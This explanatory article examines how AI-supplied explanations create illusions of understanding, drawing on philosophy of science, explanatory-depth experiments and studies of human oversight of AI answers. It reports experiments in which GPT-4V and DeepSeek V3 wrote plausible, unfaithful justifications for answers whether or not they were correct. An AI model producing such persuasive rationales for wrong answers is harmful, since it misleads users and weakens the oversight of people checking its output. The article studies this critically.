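# Illusions of understanding produced by AI-supplied explanations

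## What it means to understand an AI's answer, and to feel that one does

People who ask an AI system a question usually get reasons along with the answer, and after reading the reasons they often feel that they understand the matter. An illusion of understanding arises when that feeling exceeds what the person could do with the answer, such as apply it to a new case or notice that it is wrong. Such illusions are much older than AI, but AI systems can now produce a fluent explanation of almost anything on request, including wrong answers. An "AI-supplied explanation" is any text or display that a system gives as the reason for its answer, whether or not it reflects how the system reached that answer.

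An example from dermatology illustrates most of the problem. A lay person looks at a photograph of a mole that an AI system has labelled melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. One of the bullet points under the label reads "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The person has just learned in a short tutorial that asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma. They look back at the photograph, find the mismatch or something close to it, and agree. But the mole is a dysplastic nevus, which looks irregular and is not cancer. The bullet point is plausible and may even be true of this mole. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, describe the case among the wrong verdicts that misled people in their experiment on AI-assisted skin diagnosis.

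### The subject, the answer and the system

"I understand it now" could mean at least three things here. The person might understand the subject, meaning what melanoma is, how it differs from a harmless mole, why doctors treat asymmetry as a sign of it, and how strong that evidence is. They might understand the answer, meaning why "melanoma" is the correct verdict on this mole. Or they might understand the system, meaning why the software output "melanoma" for this photograph.

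People can have one kind of understanding without another. A dermatologist can know melanoma thoroughly and see at once why a given lesion is one, but have no idea what goes on inside the software. The engineer who built the software may be able to trace which parts of the image affected the output but be unable to tell a melanoma from a large freckle.

The bullet points provide very little of this understanding, though they seem to provide all of it. They cite a real medical criterion, so the reader feels they have learned some dermatology. They tie the criterion to the photograph, which makes the verdict look justified, and they sit directly under the verdict, where readers expect to find the system's reasons. But the criterion is little help in telling melanomas from harmless moles unless the reader has some idea how many harmless moles also meet it. The verdict is also wrong, so nobody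 can understand why this mole is melanoma.

Xu and colleagues trained an image classifier to make the diagnosis. They then sent the photograph and the classifier's label to GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that handles both images and text, and asked it to explain the reason for the diagnosis to a lay person. GPT-4V had to give reasons for whichever label it received, without access to the classifier's workings.

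An AI's answer can state true facts about its subject and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology* (2026) evaluated image-and-language models on skin photographs from public datasets and a hospital. Answers from two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, often scored near the maximum for factuality whether or not the diagnosis was right. Specificity separated right diagnoses from wrong ones much better. On the hospital photographs, MedGemma's specificity scores were 4.1 to 4.3 for correct responses and 1.1 to 1.2 for incorrect ones. So a reader who checks every medical statement in such an answer and finds them all true has learned rather little about whether the diagnosis is right.

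### Felt and tested understanding

Felt understanding is how well a person believes they understand something. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating. Xu and colleagues, for example, asked participants how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the explanations helped them understand how the AI system works. Someone who answered 6 after reading GPT-4V's bullet points would have sincerely felt that the explanations helped, even though the bullet points contained no information about the classifier beyond its verdict.

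Tested understanding is what a person can do with a result. Four abilities count towards it:

- Predicting new cases. Shown ten more photographs, the person says which moles are melanomas, or (a different skill) which ones the system will label as melanomas.
- Explaining the result unaided. With the screen off, the person tells a relative why a lopsided mole is more worrying than a round one.
- Saying what would change it. The person can say whether the verdict would survive if the mole were symmetrical but had the same ragged border.
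- Finding errors in it. The person notices that dysplastic nevi can be lopsided too, so that the mismatch cannot settle the verdict on its own.

A tester can ask for any of these abilities about the subject, the answer or the system, and people may well pass on one and fail on another. Explaining unaided is probably the easiest ability to fake, because a person can recite a memorised explanation. In *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, Mark Newman (2012) describes a physics novice who memorises Snell's law (the rule for how light bends as it passes from air into water), a few facts about raindrops, and the conclusion that a rainbow appears. The novice can recite the explanation but doesn't understand rainbows, any more than someone who has memorised one grandmaster game understands how to win at that level. A follow-up question that the memorised text doesn't cover would usually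 expose the novice's lack of understanding.

A person has an illusion of understanding, then, when their felt understanding exceeds their tested understanding. The two may often agree, and some people may understand more than they think they do.

### Trout's case against the feeling, and de Regt's reply

How much is the feeling worth as evidence? Two philosophers of science argued about this in the early 2000s, with scientific theories in mind.

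In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, J. D. Trout (2002) observes that scientists and lay people alike accept an explanation when it feels right. He takes this feeling to be a kind of confidence that someone has adequately answered the question. The feeling is not sufficient for a good explanation. Galen had it when he traced melancholy to black bile, and Ptolemy had it when he placed the earth in the middle of the universe. It is not necessary either, because people pick up a good deal of working knowledge without it. In experiments that Trout cites, participants spent several days listening to words in various voices. Afterwards they recognised words faster and with fewer errors when they heard them in those same voices, so they had learned the voices while believing that they were learning only the words.

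And yet the feeling drives acceptance. Trout suggests that it works as a stopping rule: once it arrives, people quit looking for other explanations.

Trout suggests that hindsight and overconfidence, rather than the truth of an explanation, produce the feeling of understanding. For hindsight he cites Fischhoff and Beyth, who asked people before Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union how likely various outcomes were, and later asked them to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84 percent remembered their forecasts as better than they had been. For overconfidence he cites a study in which people named the more frequent cause of death and gave odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73 percent of the time, and even at odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1, only 85 to 90 percent of the time. Trout concedes that intensive feedback can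 cure overconfidence, but says hardly anyone receives it in ordinary life. He concludes that only the accuracy of an explanation makes the feeling a valid sign of genuine understanding.

Both biases fit the mole example well. The reader already knows the verdict when weighing the bullet points, and might have taken the same outline for ordinary variation if the label had been "nevus." However, the experiments tested confidence about facts and memory for forecasts, not judgments of explanations. Trout extends the results to explanations by treating the sense of understanding as a form of confidence. That step is reasonable, but he argues for it without testing it.

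Henk de Regt (2004), in *Discussion note*, read Trout as dismissing understanding altogether and defended a pragmatic kind of understanding that still matters to knowledge. He developed the view in *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009). As Newman reports the argument, a person may know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of moving air to its pressure, and all the relevant facts about an aeroplane, and still be unable to explain why it stays up. Constructing the argument that leads from the principle to the flying plane takes skill. De Regt calls a theory intelligible when it has qualities that help scientists build models with it. A theory passes his test if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing an exact calculation, as someone familiar with the physics of gases can see that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure inside. None of this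 requires a feeling of insight, but without the skill a scientist could not derive any predictions from a true theory.

In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation*, Trout replied that de Regt had misread him and that his target had only ever been counterfeit understanding. As Newman lists Trout's conditions, genuine understanding requires a belief that is at least approximately true, enough related knowledge, and a reliable process that produced the belief. Newman finds both accounts unsatisfactory. He objects that a novice who memorised Snell's law would count as understanding under Trout's conditions. He also thinks that someone who can follow an account of how wings generate lift, but could never derive anything from it, understands why the plane stays up, which de Regt's conditions would deny.

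What survives of Trout is the negative result. The feeling is poor evidence that an explanation is correct, so asking people whether they understood does not establish that they did. His further suggestion, that the feeling may do no useful work at all, looks shakier, because he also allows that people judge their own accuracy well when they have a good theory of the matter. A dermatologist's sense that a diagnosis adds up may be worth something where a lay person's is not. (It is no guarantee: *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* argues that scientists, too, sometimes overestimate how detailed and coherent their understanding is.)

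De Regt's lasting contribution is the idea that understanding is an ability, and so can be tested. His own test is close to the first item on the list above, predicting new cases. *Scientific understanding: truth or dare* later separates understanding from truth, so that skill in using an intelligible theory is enough. That may suit the history of science, where false theories have often been productive, but it carries over badly to AI output. A person can become very good at applying the asymmetry rule to moles and, for exactly that reason, approve the wrong verdict on the dysplastic nevus. Newman's reader who can follow but not derive is in a similar position when the text comes from an AI system, since the bullet points about the mole were also easy to follow.

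### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to its reader, and faithful if it describes what actually led the system to its answer. GPT-4V's bullet points were plausible but unfaithful; if the classifier did respond to asymmetry, the match was luck. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Suppose a classifier has learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, perhaps because doctors tend to measure the moles that worry them. (*Grounding Multimodal Large Language Models with Quantitative Skin Attributes* (2025) mentions rulers, surgical skin markings and hair in connection with melanoma.) If the classifier labels a harmless mole melanoma and the explanation reads "mainly because of the ruler at the edge of the picture", the explanation is faithful even though the label is incorrect, and almost any reader would see that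 something had gone wrong.

The classifier could also have reached the same wrong verdict while really responding to the mole's lopsided shape. The original bullet point would then be faithful, plausible, and true of the mole, but the verdict would still be wrong. An explanation's faithfulness affects whether a reader can understand the system, but it doesn't show that the system's answer is correct.

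### Why finding errors matters most

For a person who must correct or approve AI output, the most important of the four abilities is telling wrong answers from right ones. In the experiment, each lay participant saw twelve photographs, and the AI verdict was right on ten of them. Someone who approves every verdict scores ten, the same as the system alone. Since the choice is between melanoma and nevus, overturning a wrong verdict gains a point and overturning a right one loses a point. A reviewer therefore improves on the system only by overturning more wrong verdicts than right ones, regardless of how well they can discuss moles. Someone who overturns every verdict corrects both errors but loses the ten correct answers.

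A person can explain from memory why a system labelled a lopsided mole melanoma, predict that it will label the next one the same way, and say which change to the outline would flip the label, all without finding out that the label is wrong. These abilities can help a reviewer who also knows where the system tends to fail.

Understanding involves more than detecting errors. A patient who understands nothing about skin would learn of the mistake from a pathologist's report on the removed mole, and a student who wants to learn dermatology has good reason to care more about explaining and predicting. The claim is only about people whose job is to stop wrong answers from getting through.

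*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) notes that nearly every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily making them better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In an interview for Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu suggests that expertise matters because an expert can check an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. The lay person with the photograph could check the explanation only against the tutorial's list of warning signs, which GPT-4V had also been instructed to follow.

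## Comparing how well people think they understand with what they can do

In 2002, the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood zippers, can openers and other familiar things, then had them explain how some of those things worked. People rated their own understanding lower afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overrate one's knowledge of how something works until one has to explain it in detail. Researchers have since applied the method to loan-scoring software and chatbots. Critics have also shown that the drop in ratings is a less direct measure of this illusion than it appears, which matters when studying people who read AI output.

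### The original procedure

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, repeated most of the procedure and described it phase by phase, and *Understanding, fast and shallow* gives the number of items. It runs like this:

1. Participants learn to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (deep, expert understanding), with examples of what shallow, partial and deep understanding look like.
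2. They rate how well they understand each of 48 items.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items and rate their understanding of those four again.
4. They answer a diagnostic question about each, which takes knowledge of the mechanism, and rate themselves again. For a hand-operated air pump, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked how pulling the handle causes air to enter the chamber.
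5. They read a short expert explanation and, in the light of it, rate how well they had understood the item beforehand.
6. They rate how well they understand it now.

The last two ratings can easily move in opposite directions. Someone who has just read how a zipper works may realise how little they knew ten minutes ago and correctly feel that they know more now.

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) ran a shorter version of the experiment online with 240 people. Participants rated how well they understood six devices, explained one, and then rated their understanding again. The average rating for the device they had explained fell from 3.99 to 3.60 on a seven-point scale. This is a Cohen's d of 0.20 (the drop measured against the spread of the ratings), which is conventionally considered small. This version left out the training on the scale,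 so the drop in the original experiment may have been a different size.

Rozenblit and Keil argued that they had found something more specific than overconfidence, because the effect depended on the kind of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the overestimate was much smaller for facts, such as national capitals, and for stories, such as film plots, and was absent for procedures. People who say they know how to make chocolate chip cookies do not lower their rating after writing out the steps. Later researchers reported the illusion in experts as well as novices, and in children. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) covers children from kindergarten to fourth grade.

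### Why a zipper is easier to overrate than a capital city

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists the reasons Rozenblit and Keil gave for illusions of understanding. One is that people overestimate how much they can recall of what they have seen. Someone who has watched zippers close thousands of times can picture one, but the picture may lack the part that makes the zipper close.

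People also mistake knowing the names of parts for knowing how the parts interact. Someone who can point out the cistern, the handle and the bowl may feel that they understand a toilet without knowing what makes the water leave the bowl. It's also hard to tell in advance whether one's own explanation would be good enough, because an explanation can always go one level deeper, whereas a person can either name the capital of Peru or not. Lastly, people recall facts and carry out procedures every day but seldom have to explain how anything works, so they get little practice at it.

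Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, likewise traces the illusion to features that other kinds of knowledge lack. Most of these features seem to make readers of AI-supplied explanations prone to the illusion. While the text is in view, they don't need to recall anything, and it includes the names of all the parts.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that ambiguous wording also played a part. The original instructions asked people how well they understood each device, without specifying what about it they should understand. People may have first rated how well they knew what a zipper does, and realized that the researchers meant the mechanism only when they had to write the explanation. Everyday English does not clearly separate these two kinds of understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks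 "How does this work?" and wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves.

In a test with 83 undergraduates, some got the original wording and others got instructions to rate how deeply they understood the physical workings of each device. The more specific wording shrank the illusion considerably (d = 0.60 across both test devices). The illusion disappeared for the air pump and got smaller for the zipper.

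People's explanations stayed shallow even when they first compared the device with similar objects, and the comparison made them overestimate their understanding more. This contradicted the researchers' other prediction, that people knew more than they managed to write down and that the comparison would bring it out.

So part of the classic effect comes from a vague question. A survey that asks staff whether they "understand" an AI system's output would have the same problem, since one person may rate how well they can operate the software and another how well they could defend its answer.

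### Explaining one thing lowers the ratings of others

Meyers and colleagues had people re-rate their understanding of all six devices after explaining one. Ratings fell for the other devices as well as the one explained, so people who had tried to explain a zipper were also less sure they understood helicopters. The usual account of the drop is that explaining a zipper reveals the gaps in one's knowledge of zippers, but in that case only the rating for the explained device should fall.

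Two more experiments each included a comparison group that typed a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The researchers also told everyone, at both ratings, that understanding meant being able to state how each step causes the next. The third experiment covered devices, natural phenomena (snow, earthquakes) and economic questions (trade with China, legal immigration).

| Experiment | What people rated again | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
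|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The device they had explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Devices they had not explained | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The device they had explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Devices they had not explained | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All devices, after copying a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The thing they had explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Things they had not explained | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
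| 3 | Everything, after copying a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

Ratings also fell among people who copied out a description of a bedroom, which should not have taught them anything about zippers. Subtracting that fall from the fall among people who wrote explanations gives a rough estimate of the effect of explaining. In the second experiment, the estimate is 0.17 points for the explained device and 0.25 for the others. In the third, it is 0.06 and 0.27. Explaining lowered ratings slightly more than copying did, but the effect was only weakly tied to the device explained.

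Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something irrelevant works better, because the pattern varied from item to item. In the third experiment, people who explained speedometers rated their understanding of speedometers higher afterwards and their understanding of everything else lower, and the same happened with snow.

Meyers and colleagues suggest that ratings may fall across topics because failing at one explanation leaves people with a general feeling of ignorance, which they apply to whatever they rate next. Or the illusion may be general overconfidence.

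Neither idea applies to the people who copied the text. They may have assumed that an experimenter who asks the same question twice thinks the first answer was too high. Other research has also found that people's first ratings on subjective scales tend to run high. In both later experiments, the explanation group was smaller than the copying group, which suggests that some people quit when they saw they had to write an explanation. Meyers and colleagues argue that if quitting had produced the effects, one would expect larger effects in the experiment where more people seem to have quit, but the effects there were smaller.

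In Rozenblit and Keil's defence, if ratings fell merely because people gave them twice, they should have fallen for cookie recipes too, and they did not. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that comparison groups in earlier studies usually showed no drop. But they also cite an unpublished 2015 manuscript by Roeder and Nelson, who found that explaining how to boil an egg could lower people's ratings of their knowledge of other things. The case for treating explanatory knowledge as special is therefore weaker than it looked in 2002.

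### What the drop leaves out

The more basic problem is that the drop is the difference between two self-ratings, so it doesn't compare how well people think they understand with how well they do on a test.

Suppose an engineer who knows zippers thoroughly spends ten minutes failing to explain how snow forms. Flustered, she lowers her rating of how well she understands zippers from 7 to 5, although she never had an illusion about them. Her neighbour, whose illusion about zippers is large, writes a fluent but entirely wrong account of how they work, feels pleased with it and keeps his rating at 6.

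The average drop does show that a little effort was enough to lower people's confidence, so many of the first ratings were probably too high. To find out whose ratings were too high, and by how much, researchers have to set the participants a task and mark it. This is probably more necessary when an AI system has supplied the explanation, because the reader can then write a passable account by repeating the system's phrases, much as Newman's novice recited the explanation of the rainbow.

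### Having access to an answer

Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that searching the internet inflates people's ratings of their own knowledge. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers the explanation that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system. Meyers and colleagues mention a similar idea from other work, that a person with a phone in their pocket may confuse access to knowledge with having it.

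Whether this is a mistake depends on what the person has to do. Someone who can quickly look up how a zipper works will get through most conversations about zippers, but they will have trouble if they don't have their phone, or if the page they find is wrong and they need to notice. A rating question should therefore state the conditions. "How well could you explain this now, without looking anything up?" is less ambiguous than "How well do you understand this?"

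### Loan predictions with coloured cells

Chromik and colleagues applied the whole procedure to AI-supplied explanations. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional lending website. Each saw a table of 16 loan requests at a time, with an AI prediction of how likely each borrower was to miss a payment. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 100. Each tree sorts borrowers by a series of simple questions. The model used seven facts about each borrower, such as credit history and number of dependents.

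The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used method that assigns each fact a share of the prediction. SHAP starts from the average, which was 32 percent, the share of requests in the data that had ended in default. Each fact about the borrower then adds or subtracts percentage points, and the total equals the prediction. For one borrower, having three or more dependents lowered the prediction by seven percentage points. The table showed facts that raised the risk in red and facts that lowered it in blue, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could call up new sets of loans or invent a borrower and see what the model predicted.

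This kind of explanation covers one borrower at a time. The same fact can matter more or less depending on the other six, so anyone who wants to know how the model behaves in general has to infer this from examples.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first version had 40 people, recruited through a university mailing list, who worked with a moderator on a video call. The other had 107 crowd workers, all with at least an undergraduate degree, who worked alone. The crowd workers began by spending a few minutes looking at predictions without explanations. Participants in both versions explored the table, wrote an account of how the model worked, predicted its output for new borrowers and finally saw how well they had done. After each stage, they rated their understanding on a seven-point scale with defined points. A 4 meant understanding which facts mattered more than others, and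 a 7 meant understanding how much each one mattered and how they interacted.

| Rating of own understanding after | With a moderator | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

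The test had eight questions. In six, participants chose which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall into, and in two they picked the riskiest or safest of three borrowers. Guessing would get 1.86 right on average. People with a moderator averaged 2.85 and people working alone averaged 2.66. These scores are about 16 percent and 13 percent of the way from the guessing level to a perfect score.

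The count is a bit harsh, since it gives no credit for choosing the neighbouring range. On average, people were a little over one range off, compared with 1.7 for guessing, so they had learned something about the model. But by rating their understanding at 4.75, they were saying they had a fair grasp of which facts mattered, which is hard to believe when their score was so close to guessing.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how the mistakes happened. One soon announced that credit history always matched the prediction, then found a loan that broke the rule. Others made up narrow rules from a few striking cases, such as that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that another factor, such as gender, also affected the prediction.

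Writing an account clearly lowered people's ratings when a moderator was present. Among people working alone it made no significant difference, and nearly all of the drop in their ratings came when they saw their results. They also spent less time writing, 6.7 minutes compared with 10.9 for those with a moderator. This weakens the case for using explanation to cure overconfidence, since the effect may depend on whether people make a real attempt. Seeing a score out of eight lowered ratings in both groups. Meyers and colleagues' objection also has less force at this stage, because people who lower their rating after seeing a poor score are responding to evidence about the thing they rated.

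The experiment is weaker evidence about the effect of the explanations. Ratings rose from 4.33 to 4.75 when the coloured cells appeared, but nobody took a test before that point, so the rise could reflect real learning or just more time with the table. No separate group took the test after seeing predictions alone. People already rated themselves above the middle of the scale without any explanation, so most of the overrating may have had little to do with SHAP.

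### The same text, with and without a chatbot

A later preprint, *Overconfidence without Understanding*, comes closer to isolating the effect of AI. The experimenters gave 102 university students four questions and asked them to predict how well they could explain the answers. One group first put the questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which returned answers the experimenters had controlled in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and the remaining students got nothing to read. Everyone then wrote explanations and rated them.

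The chatbot group showed the largest gap between what they had predicted and how they rated their explanations afterwards. Human coders also judged their explanations less accurate than those of the students who had received the texts directly, and they scored lower on automatic measures of length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning. The coders' judgment is the most useful of these measures because a long explanation with a rich vocabulary can still be wrong.

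Keeping the text constant matters because chatbots and other sources usually tell people different things. If one group asks a chatbot about inflation and another reads a textbook chapter, the chatbot users may explain inflation badly only because the chatbot's answer was shorter, vaguer or wrong. They may feel more confident because it was better written. Students learned less from a chatbot even when the text was identical, so differences in content or writing cannot explain the result.

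The comparison group also addresses much of the objection about repeated ratings. All three groups predicted first and judged themselves later, so a general tendency to give a lower second answer should have affected all of them. The written explanations test performance, which a change in ratings does not.

It is unclear which part of using the chatbot made the difference. Students who used it typed a question, read the reply in a chat window and believed that an AI had written it. They may have read less carefully because they expected to be able to ask again, or asking the question may have felt like doing some of the work. The design can't separate these possibilities. The experiment was also small, with about 34 students per group if the groups were equal in size, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it heavily.

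### A version for ten people

Someone who wants to know whether colleagues or students have understood an AI-supplied explanation can combine the better parts of these designs in an afternoon. For example, the explanation might describe how a fridge takes heat from the food compartment and releases it through coils at the back.

1. Write eight multiple-choice questions with four options each, and have someone who knows the subject check the answers. Repeating the text should not be enough to answer them. One might ask what happens to the temperature of a closed kitchen if the fridge door stays open all day (it rises). Another might ask what would happen if the coils were outside the window.
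2. Give everyone the explanation, and let them read it for as long as they like.
3. Show them one sample question that isn't in the test. Ask how well, from 1 to 7, they could explain how a fridge works without looking anything up, and how many of the eight questions they expect to get right.
4. Take the text away, have them write their explanation, and ask for the rating from 1 to 7 again.
5. Give them the test and mark it.

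The expected score is there because a rating of 6 out of 7 and a test score of 5 out of 8 are in different units, and subtracting one from the other means nothing. Expected and actual scores are both numbers of questions. Here are some invented results:

| Person | Rating after reading | Rating after explaining | Expected score | Actual score | Expected minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | +4 |
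| Ben | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Cora | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Dev | 6 | 6 | 7 | 2 | +5 |
| Ella | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Finn | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gita | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 | +4 |
| Hugo | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Iris | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Jon | 6 | 4 | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Average | 5.3 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 4.5 | +1.8 |

People's ratings of their understanding fell by 0.7 on average after they wrote their explanations, which would count as an illusion of explanatory depth under the classic procedure. As a group, they also overestimated their test scores, expecting an average of 6.3 right answers and getting 4.5.

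The two measures don't match for individuals. Cora's rating fell by two points, tied for the largest drop, yet she had predicted her score exactly. Dev kept his rating at 6 and then got two questions right, the score expected from guessing. Iris understood more than she thought. A manager who relied on the ratings would send Cora for more training but not Dev.

On a test of only eight questions, a lucky guess or two can shift anyone's score, so Ella's and Jon's gaps of two are weak evidence on their own. It makes more sense to talk to Ann, Dev, Gita and Hugo and to check their written explanations for what went wrong. The group's average gap of 1.8 is also uncertain, with a standard 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 3.4.

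These results wouldn't show that the AI caused the overconfidence, because the same ten people might have been just as wrong about fridges after reading a leaflet. To find out, researchers would need a second, larger round in which half the participants get the same text on paper. If people will have the explanation in front of them whenever they need it at work, they should also have it during the test. These questions also don't test whether Ben, who did best, would notice if the explanation were wrong. That requires a separate test with a mix of right and wrong answers.

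Showing people their marked answers at the end is worthwhile. In Chromik and colleagues' experiment, 85 percent of participants with a moderator and 69 percent of those working alone agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding better.

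## Measuring whether an explanation helps people tell right answers from wrong

To test whether people notice wrong AI answers, an experimenter has to show them some. In the standard experiment, participants see a series of AI answers, some right and some wrong, and say whether they accept each one. One group sees only the answers, and another sees the same answers with an explanation for each. Because the experimenter knows which answers are wrong, they can compare how well each group told right answers from wrong ones.

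Suppose Priya judges 20 answers, 10 right and 10 wrong. She accepts 8 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones.

- Her correct acceptance rate is the share of the right answers that she accepted: 8 out of 10, or 80 percent.
- Her false acceptance rate is the share of the wrong answers that she accepted: 6 out of 10, or 60 percent.
- The share of her accepted answers that are wrong is 6 out of 14, or 43 percent.

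The false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which depends heavily on how often the AI makes mistakes. If only one answer in a hundred were wrong, nearly everything Priya accepted would be right, even if she never caught an error.

A simpler measure is how often people agree with the AI, but it doesn't show whether they agree when the AI is right. Priya and Tom each agreed with 14 of the 20 answers. Tom accepted all 10 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so he judged 16 answers correctly, while Priya judged only 12 correctly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, raises the same problem with agreement. It defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

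### Discrimination and bias

Explanations may help people see which answers are wrong, or they may make people more willing to accept whatever they read. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people notice faint sights and sounds, measures each effect separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study people who have to catch inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

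A reader forms an impression of how right each AI answer looks and accepts any that looks right enough. Right answers look more right on average, but some wrong ones look convincing, so the impressions of right and wrong answers overlap. *Beyond detection rate* sets out the general version of the theory, in which an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. Here the signal is a right answer, and reporting it means accepting the answer.

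Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average right answer and the average wrong one on this scale of impressions. Bias, written c, is the position of the cutoff. Both come from the two acceptance rates:

d′ = z(correct acceptance rate) − z(false acceptance rate)

c = −½ × [z(correct acceptance rate) + z(false acceptance rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If heights in a town follow a bell curve, someone taller than 84 percent of residents is one standard deviation above the average, so z(84%) is 1. Someone taller than half of them is average, so z(50%) is 0, and someone taller than only 16 percent is at −1. The conversion helps because percentages are compressed near 0 and 100. The step from 94 to 99 percent is about six times as large on the curve as the step from 50 to 55 percent.

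For Priya, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(60%) is 0.25, so her d′ is 0.59 and her c is −0.55. The negative c means she leans toward accepting answers. If her d′ were 0, she would accept wrong answers as often as right ones. When half the answers are wrong, someone with no bias (c = 0) judges about 60 percent of all the answers correctly with a d′ of 0.5, 69 percent with a d′ of 1 and 84 percent with a d′ of 2.

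The bias measure, c, can't be used to tell why someone leans toward accepting answers. It falls in the same way whether explanations make every answer look slightly more right or the reader lowers their standards.

### Five ways of showing the same exam answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran this experiment with maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. In one problem, the solver had to choose the value of a definite integral from four options. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation of such a problem but usually couldn't solve it. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that generates a long stretch of reasoning before it answers.

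There were five groups of 25 people. One saw only R1's answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text R1 generated before its answer, and a third saw a summary of the trace. For the remaining two groups, the researchers gave R1's answer to a different model, DeepSeek V3. For one group, they told V3 to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was. For the other, they told it to give reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

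The acceptance rates and shares in this table come from Palod and colleagues, and d′ and c are calculated from the rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Correct acceptance | False acceptance | Accepted answers that were wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
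| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The researchers meant the problems to be too hard to check, and people who saw only the answers could barely tell right from wrong. The one-sided explanation and the trace most increased people's tendency to accept answers. The arguments for and against left that tendency about the same, and the people who saw them accepted the fewest wrong answers.

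The arguments against an answer were of some use, which is a little surprising. R1's answer to the integral was right, and V3 argued against it mostly by listing mistakes someone might make, such as forgetting a factor of one half or getting a sign wrong, without identifying any in R1's work. A reader who can't do the calculation can't tell whether R1 made any of these mistakes, though the list may still discourage them from accepting an answer just because it sounds good.

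### Were the explanations "persuasive but not informative"?

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because both make people more likely to accept an answer, whether or not it is correct. They say that only explanations that argued both for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong.

Their figures don't support this very well. Discrimination was higher in all four groups with explanations than in the group without, and it was slightly higher with the trace than with the arguments for and against. People who saw the trace accepted 54.0 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 54.2 percent for people who saw no explanation, so the rise in acceptance was entirely among right answers. The difference in discrimination doesn't depend on the assumptions behind d′, since subtracting the acceptance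 rate for wrong answers from the rate for right answers gives 6 points with the answer alone, 16 with the one-sided explanation and 21 with the trace.

Palod and colleagues also write that traces and one-sided explanations increased "false trust", their term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But that share was highest in the group that saw only the answers. The researchers acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest that people with limited knowledge couldn't tell right from wrong from the answer alone, which would mean that the explanations helped them at least somewhat.

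We also can't conclude that the explanations were informative, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. False acceptance rose from 54.2 to 58.0 percent with the one-sided explanation, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change runs from roughly −10 to +18 points, so the true effect could be a useful fall or a serious rise. The gains in d′ could also be due to chance. Even the gain of about 0.4 for the trace has an interval from about −0.1 to 0.9.

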